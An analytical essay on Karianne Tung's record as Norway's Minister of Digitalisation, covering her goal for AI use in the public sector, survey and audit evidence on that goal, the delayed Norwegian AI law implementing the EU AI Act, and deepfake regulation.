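# Karianne Tung as Norway's Minister of Digitalisation and her public positions on AI

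## What was Karianne Tung's job, and how did she see AI?

Karianne Oldernes Tung is a Norwegian Labour Party politician who served as Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance under Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre from 16 October 2023 to 11 September 2026. She was the first head of her ministry, which began work on 1 January 2024. Her views on AI mattered because she spoke for Norway on the subject while AI tools were entering office work and the EU was passing its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. She promoted the government's targets for AI in public services, worked on the national AI law and represented Norway at international AI summits.

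Tung, born in 1984, comes from Stadsbygd in Trøndelag, in central Norway. She sat in the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, from 2013 to 2017. According to her official biography, the Norwegian Government's *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance Karianne Oldernes Tung*, she served first on the health committee and then, from June 2015, on the committee for transport and communications. She has a bachelor's degree in political science from NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, and also worked there as a senior adviser, according to ABC Nyheter's *Fakta om Karianne Tung* (2026). Her last job before joining the government was as head of Trondheim Tech Port, an interest organisation for the city's technology sector. She therefore came to the post from politics and, more recently, technology advocacy, rather than from engineering or regulation.

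On the evening of 10 September 2026, Olsson and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported in *Opplysninger til NRK*, for the public broadcaster NRK, that three ministers would leave the next day and that Torgeir Micaelsen would replace Tung. Tu.no's *Flere medier* (2026) said that Adresseavisen, Dagens Næringsliv, NRK and Aftenposten had all reported that she asked Støre to replace her, but that nobody had confirmed the reports. Two weeks later, Meese (2026) wrote in *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne* ("Thanks for your efforts, Karianne") that it was still not known whether she had left by her own choice or Støre's.

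The handover was friendly. Micaelsen had been Tung's state secretary, a deputy minister, in 2024 and 2025. In Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*, Tung said she was proud to have built the digital foundation that Norway would now build on, and that she could rest a little because he was taking over.

### What the ministry controlled

Tung's portfolio extended beyond digitalisation. She was responsible for IT policy, electronic communications and public administration, as well as the state's policy as an employer, government buildings, the administration of the county governors (the state's representatives in the regions) and Norway's work on the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The first three mattered most for AI. They put her in charge of the national digitalisation strategy and of agencies such as the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, but not of other ministers'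 digital projects.

She had to explain that line in the Storting on 10 December 2025, when Kristian August Eilertsen of the opposition Progress Party asked her about Helseplattformen, a patient-record system for hospitals and municipalities in central Norway. A report published that week had described serious problems for the health workers who use it, and Eilertsen said they now spent more time on the system and less on patients. According to Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), the official record of debates, Tung replied that the health minister, not she, had constitutional responsibility for the system. Eilertsen questioned whether Norway needed a digitalisation ministry if its minister could give no firmer answer on one of the country's largest IT investments.

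Tung said each minister was responsible for the digital projects in their own sector, while she was responsible for steering and coordination across sectors. She said one reason for creating the ministry was that the state had not coordinated such projects as well as it wanted. Her staff were looking at new ways to fund and govern large projects that span several parts of government.

Both had a point. Tung described her powers correctly, but a coordinator who cannot give orders has to persuade, and in that debate she talked mostly about what she "expected" public bodies to do.

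The commentator and consultant Arild Haraldsen turned this into a general argument about the office in *Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren Norge trengte* ("Karianne Tung did not become the digitalisation minister Norway needed"). Haraldsen (2026) wrote that health is by far the largest sector and the one where digitalisation would do most for society. Yet it has its own governing structure, with regional health authorities running the hospitals and the health minister at the top. Anyone who buys IT systems for the sector must follow the law on patient records, which has strict privacy and security requirements. They are strict because a fault in a hospital system can harm a patient, while a fault in most other public systems mainly causes administrative trouble. Haraldsen concluded that the health sector steers its digitalisation independently of the digitalisation minister.

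Tung drew her examples of AI from hospitals, a sector she did not run. In the same December debate, she said AI was already helping to give patients better treatment through X-ray diagnosis and precision radiotherapy for cancer.

But Haraldsen also criticised Tung over matters within her remit as coordinator. He wrote that the ministry's own agencies had named the main obstacles to digitalisation as steering, funding, cooperation and the ability to realise gains across organisations, and that she had tackled none of them.

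AI policy was spread over several ministries. In a letter of 7 May 2025, Tung commented on AI proposals that a Storting committee was considering (Stortinget, 2025). She needed input from the ministers for research, trade, defence and justice to write it. In the letter, she credited the government with a series of strategic steps to make Norway a leading and responsible user and developer of AI.

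EU law also limited what Tung could decide. Norway is not an EU member and has no vote on EU laws, but it takes part in the single market through the EEA Agreement, a treaty that also covers Iceland and Liechtenstein. When the EU adopts a law that concerns the single market, a joint committee decides whether to add it to the agreement. If it does, Norway has to write it into national law. In a January submission to the Storting, the professional association Tekna (2024) took it almost for granted that the AI Act would count as relevant to the EEA. Most of Tung's work on AI regulation therefore consisted of preparing a Norwegian AI law (KI-loven) to implement the EU's rules.

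In June 2025 Tung and the children's minister, Lene Vågslid, went to Copenhagen to lobby the EU on an age limit for social media. Norway wanted the limit to be 15, but in November the European Parliament backed 16.

### Benefits and risks in her own words

Tung usually treated AI as one part of digitalisation, and digitalisation as a means to other ends. The fullest early statement of this view is the foreword to *Fremtidens digitale Norge* ("The digital Norway of the future"), the Norwegian Government's national digitalisation strategy of autumn 2024. She signed it with Støre, so it is as much the government's text as hers, and outsiders cannot tell which sentences she wrote. But its themes return in nearly everything she said afterwards.

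The foreword begins with Norway's need to mobilise more workers as its population ages. Businesses also need better access to skills and data, and the country has to create jobs while it cuts emissions. The foreword presents digitalisation as the tool for these tasks, not a goal in itself. The body of the strategy states more bluntly that care work will grow while the number of working-age people to do it does not.

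Tung gave the same reason in the Storting a year later, when she said that the health service had to speed up its use of technology and AI because it would not be able to find all the staff it needed. This expected shortage is also the background to her best-known policy, the goal that 80 per cent of the public sector should use AI by the end of 2025. She told the Storting that technology was perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of digitalising health care, and that the rest was changing how work flows, moving tasks between professions, reorganising and leading clearly.

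The same foreword warns of the harm screens have done to children, disinformation that spreads at record speed, deepfakes (images, video or sound that AI has made or altered to appear real) and people falling behind when technology moves fast. Elsewhere in the strategy, the Norwegian Government estimated that about 850,000 of the country's roughly 5.5 million people lacked access to digital services, could not take part digitally or were digitally vulnerable.

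The two signatories' main principle, which they drew from these dangers, was that society has to take control of technology's development if people are to trust it: "technology shall not govern our society. We shall govern technology." The principle is hard to object to, but it leaves open who "we" are when the rules come from Brussels and much of the software comes from American companies.

In her statement for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, published in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (2025), Tung again promised both to use AI's opportunities for citizens, the public sector and business, and to make sure that its development upheld democratic values and basic rights. The statement is short and general, and her priorities are somewhat clearer from her planned programme.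 She was to visit Google's AI centre to hear about protecting children online, attend workshops on AI and children's development and on women and technology, meet a UN envoy and several fellow ministers, and take a Norwegian business delegation to Mistral AI, the French developer of open language models.

Four months later, Norway hosted the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, in Lillestrøm, outside Oslo. Tung spoke on two consecutive days. In her welcome, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Welcome to Norway!* (2025), she said that digitalisation "is about people" and that the internet had to be open, inclusive and safe for everyone. She mentioned AI once in that speech, in a list of the forum's topics.

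Tung did not mention AI in her speech at the official opening, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025). She said that people had once seen the internet as a great equaliser but that it now reflected the world's tensions. She called trust, openness and digital freedom human questions as well as technical ones, and said that digital technology could also help solve global challenges. Støre mentioned AI and quantum computing in the video message that she introduced, and said that people must ask what they need to protect as well as what they can build. Hosts' speeches tend to be general, so the omission means little by itself, but it fits her habit of treating AI as part of digital policy as a whole.

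She was much more specific at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Her takeaway from the summit was that AI had to be for every country and society. She spoke to the news agency ANI about cooperation with India on energy, shipping, health technology and cybersecurity, and about the need for global standards and agreements. The Tribune ran ANI's report as *Happy that Norway, India share democratic approach to AI to benefit everyone* (2026).

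In the longer interview, NDTV's *AI A Knife, It Can Be Used To Butter Bread Or Kill*, Tung compared AI to a knife, which can butter bread or kill someone depending on how you choose to use it. She called AI a borderless technology and wanted common rules for it, partly to make AI systems comply with international and humanitarian law. Her most concrete worry was disinformation, because false content could spread within minutes and cause real harm, and she said voluntary measures were not enough to deal with it. She also said again that children had to come first.

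She also denied that regulation and innovation conflict. She argued that people avoid technology they don't trust to be ethical or reliable, and that society then misses out on its benefits. On this view, wide use of AI depends on regulation, which explains how she could call for both fast adoption and binding rules in the same interview without seeing a contradiction. The argument is weaker where people use products they distrust, as they do with social media, because trust alone then gives a government no reason to regulate. Tung also had other reasons for regulation, above all protecting children.

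The knife comparison is also limited because it attributes the danger to the user. This works for forged videos or weapons, but less well for a system that causes harm nobody chose, through an error or because it pursues something its makers did not intend.

None of these statements, from the 2024 foreword to the New Delhi interviews, addresses AI that escapes human control, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or catastrophic misuse. The remark about killing and the appeal to humanitarian law come closest, but they concern what people do with AI. The paragraphs around the line about governing technology are about trust, fairness, children and disinformation, though the line may sound like a comment on loss of control.

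### How she came across

Tung's enthusiasm for AI shaped her reputation. In *Meir av alt, raskare* ("More of everything, faster"), published in the left-wing daily Klassekampen, Åsnes (2026) wrote that everyone agreed she was highly committed to the job, and asked whether she was perhaps too committed. Critics accused her of cheering on the American technology companies. The researcher Jill Walker Rettberg debated AI with Tung before students in Trondheim. In *Debating AI with politicians at Samfundet*, Rettberg wrote that she had been deeply concerned about Tung's targets for AI in the public sector, but found the minister more knowledgeable and nuanced than the media often made her look. A single debate is weak evidence, but Rettberg's view carries some weight because she was a critic of the policy.

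The IT industry praised Tung's work when she left, Mehammer (2026) reported that day in *Høye forventninger til arvtakeren* ("High expectations of the successor"). Henning Meese, the editor of Computerworld Norway, went further in his editorial of 25 September 2026. He reviewed thirty years of ministers responsible for public digitalisation, beginning with Bendik Rugaas in 1996, and found only a handful who had made any mark. He wrote that there were good arguments for calling Tung the most visible and the clearest minister the role had ever had. He credited her with setting ambitious goals for AI, raising Norway's dependence on the large technology companies as a problem, and being decisive about the age limit for social media. He thought she had been a good spokesperson for the Labour government's policy, even if one could disagree with it. Haraldsen, who judged her far more harshly, also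 granted that she had been clear in public debate. Meese wrote that what matters is getting something done, but that a minister the public recognises is a kind of precondition for having the debate at all.

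## Why did she want the public sector to use AI, and did it?

Tung wanted public services to use AI because she expected a labour shortage as the population aged. AI can take over some routine office work, such as drafting, summarising and searching documents, which gives employees more time for work that needs a person. Because the shortage is already on its way, public bodies should start soon. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år* ("AI use in central government doubles in eighteen months"), Tung called AI one of the core tools for renewing the public sector and said new technology could help put staff where they were needed most.

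Even her critics accepted the premise. The state auditors' press presentation of September 2024, Riksrevisjonen's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024), cited a forecast that municipal health and care services alone will need over 100,000 more full-time workers by 2040. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon that AI could save the public sector the labour of 155,000 full-time workers a year. The Menon estimate is uncertain. According to a footnote in the full audit, the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), Menon used the AI model GPT-4 to estimate how much AI could be used in different kinds of jobs, then multiplied the results by employment figures. The auditors rewrote the footnote in October 2025 to make the uncertainty clearer.

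The argument's weak point is that saving staff time does not necessarily fill vacant posts. Helping caseworkers write letters faster eases the shortage in care only if their offices hire fewer people and those they would have hired go into care instead, or if AI also saves time in the care services. Tung told the Storting that digitalising health care was mostly a matter of reorganising work, which suggests that she knew this.

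She was optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. At the first meeting of the government's digitalisation forum in 2024, she said that faster use of AI would free up labour and create new jobs, according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsforum skal sette fart på digital og grønn omstilling*. That September, Prime Minister Støre made the argument more broadly in *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar* (2024). He said that Norway loses more than 300,000 jobs every year and gains more than 300,000 new ones, because it accepts new technology and looks after people in the transition.

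A country short of workers can free up labour and create jobs at the same time. But freeing up labour still requires some public jobs to shrink or disappear, and the people who held them may live in the wrong place or have the wrong training for the vacancies. On 2 October 2026, three weeks after Tung left office, the government signed an agreement with the main employers' organisations and unions on introducing AI at work while protecting employees' rights, as Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026) reported.

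### What the 80 per cent goal meant

Tung announced in April 2024 that 80 per cent of the public sector should use AI by 2025. Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Norway* (2025), a study for Google, quotes her as saying "the entire public sector", which includes municipalities and counties as well as central government. The deadline was ambiguous at first because the Norwegian phrase "innen 2025" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Støre set it at the end of 2025 in a speech that September.

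Interpretations of the goal varied. *Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* (2025), a report by the consultancies Rambøll and Comte Bureau for Tung's ministry, describes it as a goal for 80 per cent of central government bodies. None of these versions defined "use". Eighty per cent of the public sector could mean 80 per cent of its organisations, its employees or its tasks, which are very different ambitions. The people who ran the surveys chose to count organisations.

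In its strategy that autumn, the Norwegian Government added a later, narrower target: all central government bodies should use AI in their work by 2030, up from 43 per cent. The government took the 43 per cent from the auditors, who had counted simple software bots as AI but not ordinary use of ready-made tools such as ChatGPT. The ministry's own employer survey covers those tools, so an office whose staff had used ChatGPT since 2023 could go from being counted as a non-user to being counted as a user without changing anything it did.

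### The objections

Lisa Reutter, a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, told NRK that the 80 per cent goal was so unrealistic that she almost had to laugh. She wanted the government to identify problems before offering solutions, and she saw a lack of funding, skills and political goals, according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024). Tung was in the United States with Crown Prince Haakon and a business delegation at the time, and the article includes no reply from her. Tung usually says that digitalisation is a tool and not a goal in itself, which is consistent with Reutter's view but doesn't specify which problems the 80 per cent goal was supposed to solve.

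The auditors' criticism five months later was more convincing because they had collected data. They surveyed about 200 agencies and state-owned companies. In a more detailed survey, more than 100 people in 66 of these organisations described nearly 200 AI systems. The auditors also studied four projects closely, at the Tax Administration, the Labour Inspection Authority, the Public Service Pension Fund and St. Olav's Hospital. Fewer than half of the organisations had any experience with AI, and fewer than one in five of those without experience planned to start using it. More than half of the systems used only simple models, and about half of the respondents to the detailed survey had struggled with missing or poor data.

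The auditors concluded that Tung's ministry had done too little to help the public sector use AI, and called this "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism. This was a little hard on her, since the data covered 2018 to 2023 and her ministry opened in 2024. But when the auditors pointed out that nobody had carried out the review of laws hindering useful AI that the government's 2020 AI strategy called for, her ministry replied that the strategy did not require a broad review. It said each ministry and agency had to judge the need for itself, and Tung later relied on the same division of responsibility in the Storting.

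Unclear law matters most when an authority decides on someone's benefits, taxes or permits. The National Audit Office of Norway found that the legal basis for processing personal data at Nav, the welfare agency, was still unresolved, although the Data Protection Authority had raised the issue in January 2022. The auditors also warned that AI could discriminate, citing an Amazon system that favoured men's CVs because it was trained on data from a department where the employees were men. Decisions that nobody can explain are also hard to appeal, and Haraldsen cited concerns from the Data Protection Authority and others that AI can undermine legal safeguards in public administration.

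Tung's main answer to such worries was binding regulation, especially the planned Norwegian AI law. The auditors had already written that adapting to the EU's rules would not by itself remove the uncertainty about existing laws.

Haraldsen also objected to the goal itself. He wrote that it was impossible to measure meaningfully, counted activity instead of results, and turned AI into an end in itself. A crude target has some merit at the start, because a government can count users long before it can measure benefits, and a simple number gets the attention of agency heads. But the government should replace such a target with one for results once most public bodies have begun using AI, and the 2030 target also counts users.

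### How many bodies used it

The most favourable figures come from the employer survey, which the ministry sends to HR managers in central government. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that the share of bodies using AI rose from 34 per cent in autumn 2023 to 70 per cent by spring 2025. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Statens arbeidsgiverbarometer 2024-1* (2024), the summer edition, went to 196 managers, and 122 answered. It asked whether they knew if their organisation had adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, in work outside HR.

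Any amount of use counted as a "yes", so the percentage does not distinguish between the ministry's own examples, which ranged from writing job advertisements to case handling. On a separate question about HR work only, the share was lower, at 41 per cent, up from 19 per cent the year before, according to Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*.

In autumn 2024, a survey was sent to more than 8,000 public-sector employees, and just over half answered. Only two in ten of those who answered said they used generative AI to some or a large degree. Rambøll and Comte Bureau compared this with the employer survey, in which 71 per cent of HR managers said their organisation had adopted it. The gap was partly because many bodies had limited AI tools to pilot projects and test groups. The consultants interviewed staff at ten bodies, none of which had made the licensed version of Microsoft's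 Copilot, which can search internal documents, widely available. Some interviewees also thought that colleagues were using tools such as ChatGPT more than their managers knew, so official accounts may miss some use.

Central government is also only part of the public sector, so the best test of the 80 per cent goal is Ramboll's *IT i praksis 2026* (2026), an annual survey that includes municipalities and counties. The share of public bodies using AI was 20 per cent in 2024, 54 per cent in 2025 and 66 per cent in 2026. Ramboll collected the 2026 answers between February and April, just after the deadline, so on this measure the government missed its goal by 14 percentage points.

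Whether the public sector met the goal depends on how much use of AI counts. Ramboll counted bodies that had adopted AI to at least "some degree" in their internal processes and services. Another 26 per cent answered "to a small degree", and if they are included, the public sector easily met the goal. Including them is probably too generous, because when Ramboll asked about AI in another way, three in ten public bodies said they had not started. Of all the bodies, 62 per cent chose "some degree", which leaves only about 4 per cent that used AI to a large or very large degree.

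Municipalities may account for most of the change, since they and the counties were 182 of the 245 public bodies that replied. Between 2021 and 2024, only about 15 per cent of municipalities had reported experience with AI. By 2026 they were slightly ahead of central government in at least one simple use, rewriting official texts in plain language, according to *Rapport Klarspråk 2026* (2026) from Språkrådet, the Norwegian language council. But Ramboll found that 47 per cent of municipalities saw high investment costs as a large or very large barrier, against 23 per cent of central government bodies.

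Reutter was therefore right that the government would miss the goal, but use grew much faster than her laughter implied. Her demand for skills and support still looks justified. In 2026, 42 per cent of public bodies called lack of skills a large or very large barrier, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and only one in seven felt they got good support on AI from the national authorities.

It is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to Tung. Ready-made AI tools improved and became easier to get in the same years, and private companies adopted them without a government target. In Ramboll's survey, about six in ten small and medium-sized companies were testing, using or developing AI, compared with seven in ten public bodies. The private sample was small, at around 160 companies, but the comparison suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway.

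### Did it save time or money?

In 2026, public bodies mostly used AI for simple tasks. Ramboll found that 59 per cent used it daily to analyse documents and write drafts, 43 per cent ran chatbots or similar assistants, and 28 per cent used it for help with case handling and understanding regulations. Only 17 per cent had AI built into their specialist systems, for example to support decisions, and 5 per cent used it for predictions, such as when something will need maintenance.

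The better-documented successes come from the rarer kind of system, which does one narrow job. Since 2014 the Tax Administration has used a model that predicts which tax returns contain wrong deductions, and the auditors found that it had made inspections much more efficient. At St. Olav's Hospital, a microscope with built-in AI classifies cells for cancer diagnosis, and specialists check the results. The microscope saves time and has improved the quality of the analyses. The hospital had to adapt its system to its own patients, whereas a public body can reach the 80 per cent goal far more cheaply by buying a text tool.

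Managers do report gains from the simple tools. In 2026, 83 per cent said AI had sped up work at least to some degree, and 63 per cent reported better quality. Fewer reported lower costs (37 per cent) or smaller staffs (10 per cent), though both shares had risen since 2025. These figures reflect managers' impressions rather than measured savings in hours or kroner. Haraldsen's claim that nobody can demonstrate concrete gains is too sweeping, given the tax and hospital examples, but it fits most of the AI that public bodies have adopted.

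Ramboll's explanation is that individual employees save time, but other tasks absorb it because nobody has decided what to use it for. Only one in ten central government bodies had set concrete targets for what AI should achieve. The staffing figure is reassuring for anyone worried about public jobs, but it is a problem for Tung's argument, which depended on AI freeing workers for other work.

Central government's IT costs rose by 22 per cent after inflation between 2019 and 2024, according to *Spredt nytte, konkret kostnad* ("Scattered benefit, concrete cost"), published in 2026 by DFØ, the state's agency for public and financial management. The figure covers all IT, and most of the period came before the AI boom, so it cannot show whether AI costs more than it saves. To find out, agencies would have to record how long a task took before they introduced AI, how long it takes now, and what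 employees do with any time saved.

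## How did she want AI and deepfakes regulated?

Tung wanted Norway to have the same AI rules as the EU, and to have them early. In January 2024, while the EU was still finishing the AI Act, she went to Brussels to meet people working on it. Digi.no's *IT-ministeren til Brüssel for å diskutere KI-regulering* (2024) quoted her as saying that her ministry would not sit and wait. It was already studying how to organise supervision and preparing a fast track.

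Her reasons changed little after that. In August 2024 she told NRK that regulating AI was important to keep people safe and to make use of the technology, according to Digi.no's *Nkom foreslått som regulatør av kunstig intelligens* (2024). In March 2025 she said the government was putting Norway "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU", in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). In her letter to the Storting that May, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Svar på representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentant Christian Tybring-Gjedde* (2025), she added that the law would make regulation predictable and give Norwegian business the same conditions as in the rest of Europe.

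Tung's point about equal conditions is strongest for firms with customers in the EU. They have to follow the AI Act anyway, so a separate Norwegian law would only give them a second set of rules to learn. Applying the Act in Norway gives a company that sells only there new duties but no new market. For that company, the case depends on Tung's other argument, that people use AI more willingly when they trust it.

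### What the AI Act requires

The act sorts AI systems into four levels by how much harm they could do. The levels and most of the examples below come from a summary by Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, which Digi.no reprinted in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

| Risk | What the act requires | Example | In the EU from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A total ban | Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour | February 2025 |
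| High | Testing, documentation and supervision | Software that sorts job applications | December 2027 |
| Limited | Clear labels and information for users | A customer-service chatbot | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Nothing specific | A spellchecker | No duties |

A system's risk level depends largely on what people use it for. A language model can be a minimal risk when it corrects spelling but a high risk when it ranks job applicants. The ministry said there were relatively few high-risk systems, so the act would not do much to slow innovation. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but Nkom's examples of high-risk areas include health, education and the courts, where the state is the main employer. The public bodies that Tung urged to use AI will have few of these duties if they use it only for drafting and summarising, but many more if they use it in decisions about people.

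Large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are subject to separate transparency and copyright requirements. In September 2024 the EU's AI Office was consulting on a code of practice for them, and Tung urged Norwegians to reply. She said they had a chance to influence how the rules would treat such models, according to Digi.no's *Kjøreregler for store KI-modeller*. Norway had no vote on the act itself, so this was one of its few opportunities to shape the rules.

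### Who would supervise and advise

Norway needed an authority to enforce the act. The state agency DFØ recommended Nkom, and Tung said in August 2024 that she hoped to decide that autumn. The ministry announced in March 2025 that it had chosen Nkom, which would coordinate the authorities that supervise each sector and serve as Norway's contact point with the EU.

Advice was to come mainly from KI Norge, a new unit in the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. KI Norge would also house the regulatory sandbox and run it with Nkom and the Data Protection Authority. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), the ministry's instructions to the agency, explains how the sandbox should work. A company brings in an AI system before putting it on the market, then develops, trains and tests it while the authorities watch. They help the company find risks to health, safety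 and basic rights, and make sure the system meets the AI Act and other laws. The Data Protection Authority joins projects that process personal data. Start-ups and smaller companies should benefit most.

Some politicians wanted more than this. Christian Tybring-Gjedde, a member of the Storting, had asked for temporary, controlled exemptions from existing rules so that organisations could test AI. In her May 2025 letter answering his proposals, Tung pointed to the sandbox, which the ministry designed to help companies comply with the rules, not to exempt them from those rules.

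Sharing the work between three agencies also risked overlap. A small municipality with a question about a chatbot could reasonably ask any of them, and the Data Protection Authority already had its own sandbox. So in June 2025 the ministry told the agencies to agree by November on who should advise on what.

Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, supported Nkom's role in its response to the draft law, *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, but doubted that Nkom had the resources for everything the government had given it. It wanted a survey of how many lawyers with an understanding of technology the various supervisory authorities had. The union Parat had gone further and proposed a separate authority for algorithms. Juristforbundet also agreed with the draft that supervisory authorities should be able to fine public bodies as well as companies, because otherwise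 the state would escape rules that everyone else had to follow. An agency that rushed to meet Tung's own target for AI in government could then be fined.

KI Norge opened in June 2026, slightly before the August start the ministry had asked for. *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use* (Kragh, 2026) puts the formal launch in mid-June, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge* says it was on a Friday, which suggests 12 June. Tung launched it with its director, Hans Christian Holte, a former head of the welfare agency Nav. She said it was for organisations that wanted to use AI but did not know whether they were allowed to or where to start, or could not afford consultants.

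Holte told Kragh that KI Norge would grow gradually, stay fairly small and work through others. The government proposed 45.1 million kroner for it in the 2027 budget. Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* ("What should KI Norge have to show for itself in three years, Micaelsen?"), could see what the money was for but found it harder to see what it would improve in Norway. Haraldsen had made much the same complaint about the 80 per cent goal. It is early to judge a six-month-old unit, but now would be a good time to decide what it should achieve.

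### The fast track slows down

In March 2025 Tung announced that the ministry would circulate a draft law before the summer and that it would take effect from late summer 2026. The ministry narrowly met the first deadline, circulating the draft on 30 June 2025, according to *Norway's new AI Act* by the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig. It then planned to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2026.

Several respondents to the consultation wanted faster action or stricter rules. Four press organisations wrote in Norsk Presseforbund's *Høring* (2025) that Norway was already behind in ensuring that AI respected human rights and democracy. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Consumer Council, welcomed the government's wish to move quickly. It also wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), and was most concerned about commercial use.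 The Data Protection Authority proposed a national ban too, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). The AI Act bans only some uses of this technology and lets countries go further, so this was one of the few questions on which a Norwegian minister could shape the rules.

The European Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package, on 19 November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that it would postpone the rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027. *AI-omnibus*, from the industry association Dansk Industri, explains that the EU wanted standards and guidance to be ready first. The deadline for AI in products such as lifts and toys moved to August 2028. The EU adopted the changes on 8 July 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,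 a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Norwegian government did not present a bill in spring 2026. On 2 August, Tung told the news agency NTB in an email that the government would consult on the EU's changes that autumn and aimed to present a bill in spring 2027. This was a year later than planned, and she gave no new date for the law itself. She said progress also depended on negotiations with the EU about adapting the AI Act and incorporating it into the EEA Agreement.

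The simplification package is a good excuse for part of this. Tung could not have known about it when she set her timetable in March 2025, and there was little point in asking the Storting to pass rules that the EU was about to change. The EEA negotiations are a weaker excuse. In a December 2024 note reproduced on europalov.no, a website that tracks EU laws on their way into Norway, the ministry wrote that the AI Act requires an Article 103 reservation, which in practice means that the act cannot bind Norway through the EEA Agreement until the Storting consents. So the ministry knew about this extra step before Tung promised a law for late summer 2026.

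Her ministry was also slow to update its public statements. In May 2026 her state secretary, Marte Ingul, told a Japanese-Norwegian business conference that Norway was adopting the act "on Europe's timeline", although the EU's bans had already been in force for fifteen months (Ingul, 2026, *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*). Even in March 2025, Tung's "same starting line" was slightly overstated, because the bans had started on 2 February that year, according to the same press release.

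Micaelsen has so far kept to Tung's revised plan. On 30 October 2026 the government opened the consultation on the EU's changes, which he said would simplify the rules and give businesses more room to test products (Teige, 2026, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*). As of early December, Norway still has no AI law.

The delay has mattered less than it might seem for the most demanding rules, the high-risk duties. These don't start in the EU until December 2027, so Norway could still introduce them at the same time if the Storting passes a bill earlier that year. But Norwegians have gone without the bans and the labels, which protect ordinary people most directly. *Nye KI-regler* ("New AI rules"; Funderud, October 2026) reported that California had banned employers from using AI to read their employees' emotions, and that the ban would soon come to Norway too, with exceptions. Employees in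 the EU have had that protection since February 2025.

### Deepfakes

In October 2023, just after Tung took office, a false account in her name announced that the former prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland had died. Such a hoax doesn't require AI. Norwegian criminal law already makes it an offence to impersonate someone for gain or to cause harm, whether a person or a machine wrote the message, but finding the offender is hard.

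When realistic AI video appeared in February 2024, the Liberal Party called for faster rules. Tung had promised her fast track only weeks earlier, so they disagreed more about speed than direction, and the party's impatience now looks reasonable. In June 2025, she called for AI images on products to be labelled. Such images are a milder form of deception, but far more people encounter them, since anyone who shops online can be misled by a picture of something that does not exist.

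The EU's labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must clearly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest, and must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. They risk large fines if they don't. The simplification package gave them until December 2026 to add the required watermarks, which make AI content traceable. According to Dansk Industri, the package also introduces new bans on manipulated AI content.

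None of this applies in Norway yet, although Norwegian companies have to comply when people in the EU use their AI systems. Tung told NTB that the delay did not leave AI unregulated. "Norway is well equipped to meet new technology through technology-neutral rules," she said. She named the laws on privacy, crime and copyright, which also apply to AI.

Tung is right that existing law already applies when, for example, a diet pill company posts an AI-made video of a well-known doctor recommending its pills without the doctor's consent. The doctor's face and voice are personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using them. If it tricks customers into paying for something worthless, it may be guilty of fraud. The Copyright Act protects whoever filmed the footage the company copied, and it also restricts publishing photographs of people without their consent.

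Suppose instead that the doctor agreed to the video for a fee but was never filmed. Most of those objections would no longer apply. The pills may still be useless, but other laws cover false advertising. None of the three laws Tung named generally requires the company to tell viewers that the recommendation is synthetic, though EU law would. A label would protect everyone who watches, whereas existing law mainly protects the person in the video, the owner of the footage and people who lose money.

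A label also works earlier than courts and regulators, which usually step in after someone has complained, when the video may already have reached most of its audience. In New Delhi, Tung had warned about how fast such videos spread and called for more than voluntary measures. Yet in August 2026, Norwegian companies could mostly decide for themselves whether to label deepfakes aimed at a purely Norwegian audience. "Well equipped" therefore fairly described Norway's protection of people whose faces are used without permission, but overstated its protection of everyone else.

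Labels also have limits. The AI Act puts duties mainly on developers, suppliers and organisations that use AI, and people who set out to deceive will not label their work. A label would have done nothing about the Brundtland hoax. Norway will still rely on ordinary criminal law for the worst cases once the AI law is in force, because the ministry left criminal penalties out of the draft. According to Juristforbundet, which supported the omission, the ministry thought it would be very hard to define new crimes precisely in such a fast-changing field, and that it could be difficult to prove who was to blame when many people had helped build and use a system.

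Denmark's government tried another approach in July 2025, when it consulted on a bill that would let people block AI imitations of their appearance or voice, have them removed and claim compensation (Preiss, 2025, *Denmark seeks views on bill to protect individuals from digital reproductions*). The Norwegian rule on photographs is narrower, since it doesn't cover voices and predates AI-generated images. A right like the Danish one would help a doctor who was imitated without consent, but it wouldn't help viewers if the doctor had agreed to the imitation.

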